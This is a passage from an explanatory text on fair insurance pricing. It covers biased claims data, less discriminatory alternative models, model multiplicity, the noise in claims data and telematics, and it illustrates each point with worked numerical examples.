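A lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay, and a mortgage approval is a poor proxy for that. Paid claims, however, are the cost that premiums have to cover, whatever caused them. This is a strong objection to the argument from biased records, but prejudice can still affect which claims an insurer pays and how it predicts future claims.

Biased claims handling can make a group look cheaper to insure than it should. Suppose group B's insured losses average €180 a year, but claims staff wrongly reject a fifth of them by value. The insurer then pays €144, which is an accurate premium for the poor cover that group B receives. The same happens if members of group B don't report losses because they distrust the insurer. In both cases the bias lowers the group's predicted cost, the opposite of what the argument requires. Paying the claims fairly would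 correct this and raise the accurate premium.

Over-recorded losses are more plausible in liability insurance, because somebody has to decide who caused the accident. Suppose drivers from the two groups collide and are equally at fault on average, but police and insurers blame the driver from group B 60% of the time. Group B's liability claims from these accidents then cost 1.5 times as much as group A's. Equal prices would more accurately reflect how people drive, but they would predict the insurer's costs less accurately. A regulator has to decide whether premiums should reflect driving or claim costs, much as the hospital had to choose between predicting costs and illness.

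Biased policing of traffic offences distorts a rating factor rather than the claims data. Suppose 20% of drivers in each of two equally large groups, A and B, are careless and cost €400 a year in claims, while the rest cost €150, so both groups average €200 per driver. Police ticket half of the careless drivers in each group, but also one in eight careful drivers in group B. An insurer that prices only by tickets charges €317 with a ticket and €179 without one, so drivers pay an average of €207 in group B and €193 in group A.

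Here the claims are correct, and comparing each group's premiums with its claims reveals the overcharge. The discrimination-free price doesn't fix it. Ticketed drivers in group B cost less to insure than those in group A, and there are more of them, so weighting the groups equally raises the premium for ticketed drivers. With premiums scaled to cover total claims, the gap between the groups widens from €14 to €16. A better measure of careless driving would help more. Lenders face a similar problem because, as Fallah and colleagues note, credit scores predict default less reliably for historically underserved groups.

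In the Federal Trade Commission's data, African Americans had higher paid claims relative to their premiums than white drivers did, so insurers did not overcharge them by that standard. But those totals cannot show whether insurers treated similar accidents alike. To find out, researchers would need to compare how insurers settle similar losses for different groups, or check claims against an independent record of the same accidents.

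An insurer can use new claims to test one version of the argument about biased records. If the records come from a period of unfair treatment that has since ended, prices based on them will be too high for the affected group relative to its new claims. Correcting those prices would improve accuracy even by the insurer's own standard.

### Equally accurate models

The search for fairer models has legal consequences under US employment, lending and housing law. Even if a company shows that its business needs a policy with unequal effects, a plaintiff can win by presenting a *less discriminatory alternative*, like the one Auerbach and colleagues tested for at the hospital. The Federal Trade Commission looked for such an alternative to credit-based insurance scores and did not find one.

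Models can be equally accurate overall yet make different predictions for particular people, which is called *model multiplicity*. Small choices, such as the random numbers used in training, can produce these differences. Many researchers therefore expect some equally accurate models to have smaller group disparities than others. If so, a company could choose one of them without losing overall accuracy.

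Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, searched for a less discriminatory model by retraining up to 100 times, on random resamples of the training data or with new random seeds. They chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second dataset and tested it on a third. One task was to predict which people in a US dataset earned more than $50,000. They measured performance by *utility*, the share of actual positives selected minus a multiple of the share of actual negatives selected.

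| Model, method of retraining | Change in selection gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −0.045 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −0.017 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, resampling | −0.010 | +0.012 |
| Random forest, new random numbers | −0.006 | +0.013 |

The random forest became both fairer and more useful, but its selection gap narrowed by at most one percentage point. The decision tree's gap narrowed the most. On German credit data, the only lending task, no change was significant, partly because the dataset was small and the initial gap was tiny.

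Even a careful search can miss the fairest model. The version of the resampled random forest that Laufer and colleagues chose was the fairest candidate on new data only 37% of the time. They therefore caution against punishing companies for rejecting a model that later turns out to be fairer.

They also show why a court cannot rely on past data alone. Someone who already knows the outcomes can write a rule that fits one dataset perfectly and has no disparity on another, for example by listing which individuals to accept, but that rule would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by how well a reasonable person would expect it to perform in future. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately, and proposes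 a statistical test of whether such an alternative exists.

Finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information could efficiently find a close approximation. They also calculate the highest utility possible with equal selection rates. They find that this limit matters only for extremely accurate models, so a company could rarely use it as a defence.

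That limit assumes the outcomes are known in advance. Suppose an insurer in the simple postcode case wants to flag likely theft victims, and its utility is the share of victims it finds minus its false alarm rate. If it knew the outcomes, it could equalise flagging rates and still reach a utility of 0.997. If it knows only postcodes, it can equalise the rates only by flagging the same share of each postcode, which gives a utility of zero. Flagging everyone in South would give 0.17. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not guarantee a usable model.

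### How much room noisy claims leave

Insurance claims are so noisy that very different prices can look equally accurate. *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness* (Boucher and Pigeon, 2024) compared models of claim frequency on car insurance data from a major Canadian insurer. XGBoost's mean squared error was only 1.4% lower than that of a GLM that drops unhelpful variables. If XGBoost's predictions were close to the true claim frequencies, the GLM's were typically wrong by about 0.024 claims per policy, more than half the average frequency, which was probably around 0.04. Chance may explain part of such a small difference in error.

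An insurer could use this uncertainty to adopt fairer prices, but those prices may be less accurate even if a test cannot detect the difference. In the simple postcode case, charging €125 in North and €175 in South instead of €100 and €200 cuts the gap between the groups from €60 to €30. Every price is then wrong by €25, but RMSE rises by only 0.02%. In a test on 10,000 policies, these prices would look more accurate than the correct ones about 15% of the time. With 100,000 policies, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

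Equally accurate price lists also leave less freedom than equally accurate yes-or-no models, because an insurer can average them. For any two price lists π₁ and π₂,

error of the average price = average of the two errors − ¼ × average of (π₁ − π₂)²,

where each error is a mean squared error. If two lists are equally accurate and typically differ by €40, averaging them lowers the mean squared error by 400. An insurer that picks the fairer of the two therefore gives up a more accurate alternative. Multiplicity matters more where an insurer accepts or refuses customers, since tiny changes in predicted risk can move people across the cutoff.

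### Measuring driving directly

Even without a fairness constraint, better data can reduce the need for proxies. Similarly, Smith and colleagues found that better data made property assessments both more accurate and less regressive. In car insurance, the main candidate for better data is *telematics*, in which a device or phone app records how far, when and how a person drives.

Suppose men drive 20,000 km a year and women 10,000 km, and every 1,000 km costs the insurer €10. Without mileage data, an insurer that may not use sex charges everyone €150, although men cost €200 and women €100. With mileage data, it can charge each driver €10 per 1,000 km, and knowing their sex would not make the price more accurate. Using mileage removes the pricing error but creates a €100 gap between men's and women's average premiums, so it moves prices away from demographic parity. Distance is probably the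 best telematics predictor of claims, according to *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022), though other driving data may improve predictions further.

Boucher and Pigeon tested whether telematics could replace five sensitive factors: age, sex, marital status, credit score and territory. They built models from telematics and ordinary rating factors, then checked whether the sensitive factors could still predict the models' errors. They ran the test on 100,000 synthetic policies modelled on the Canadian insurer's data and repeated it on the original data.

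Age lost most of its predictive power in both datasets. Sex and marital status also became less useful, but they had predicted little to begin with. Territory and credit score seemed much less important in the synthetic data, but this mostly did not hold in the real data. Telematics therefore did the least to replace the two factors that raise the most concern about ethnicity. The insurer had no data on ethnicity, so the study could not measure the effect on ethnic groups.

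Telematics data may also be a proxy for the sensitive factors. It replaced them more fully in XGBoost than in a GLM, which Boucher and Pigeon attribute to XGBoost's flexibility. A flexible model might also infer a driver's age from the days and hours they drive. Age would then stop predicting the missed claims even though the model still used it indirectly, so this test cannot distinguish a direct measure of risk from a new proxy. Hard braking and acceleration are less likely to be proxies because they correlated very little with the sensitive factors.

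*From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) uses the same synthetic data and classes hard braking, hard acceleration and rush-hour driving, all measured by telematics, as things a driver can change, unlike age, sex or credit score. This strengthens the case for basing prices on them, since a higher price gives people a reason to drive more safely. But someone with fixed working hours may not be able to avoid driving at rush hour.

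Only 10% to 15% of the Canadian insurer's customers had chosen telematics. They tended to be technology enthusiasts, or young and high-risk drivers looking for a discount on expensive cover, so the results may not hold for everyone else. *A Telematics Case Study* (Bender, 2025) lists distrust, an older car and the lack of a smartphone among the barriers to joining.

Those barriers can raise prices for careful drivers who stay out. Suppose 500 careful drivers cost €200 each to insure, 500 careless ones cost €400, and all of them pay €300. If 400 of the careful drivers join a telematics scheme and pay €200, the other 600 customers cost €367 on average, and each pays that amount. The root excess error falls from €100 to €58, so prices are much more accurate overall. But the 100 careful drivers outside the scheme now pay €67 more, and if they stayed out because they cannot afford a smartphone,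 the customers least able to pay the increase are the ones who bear it.
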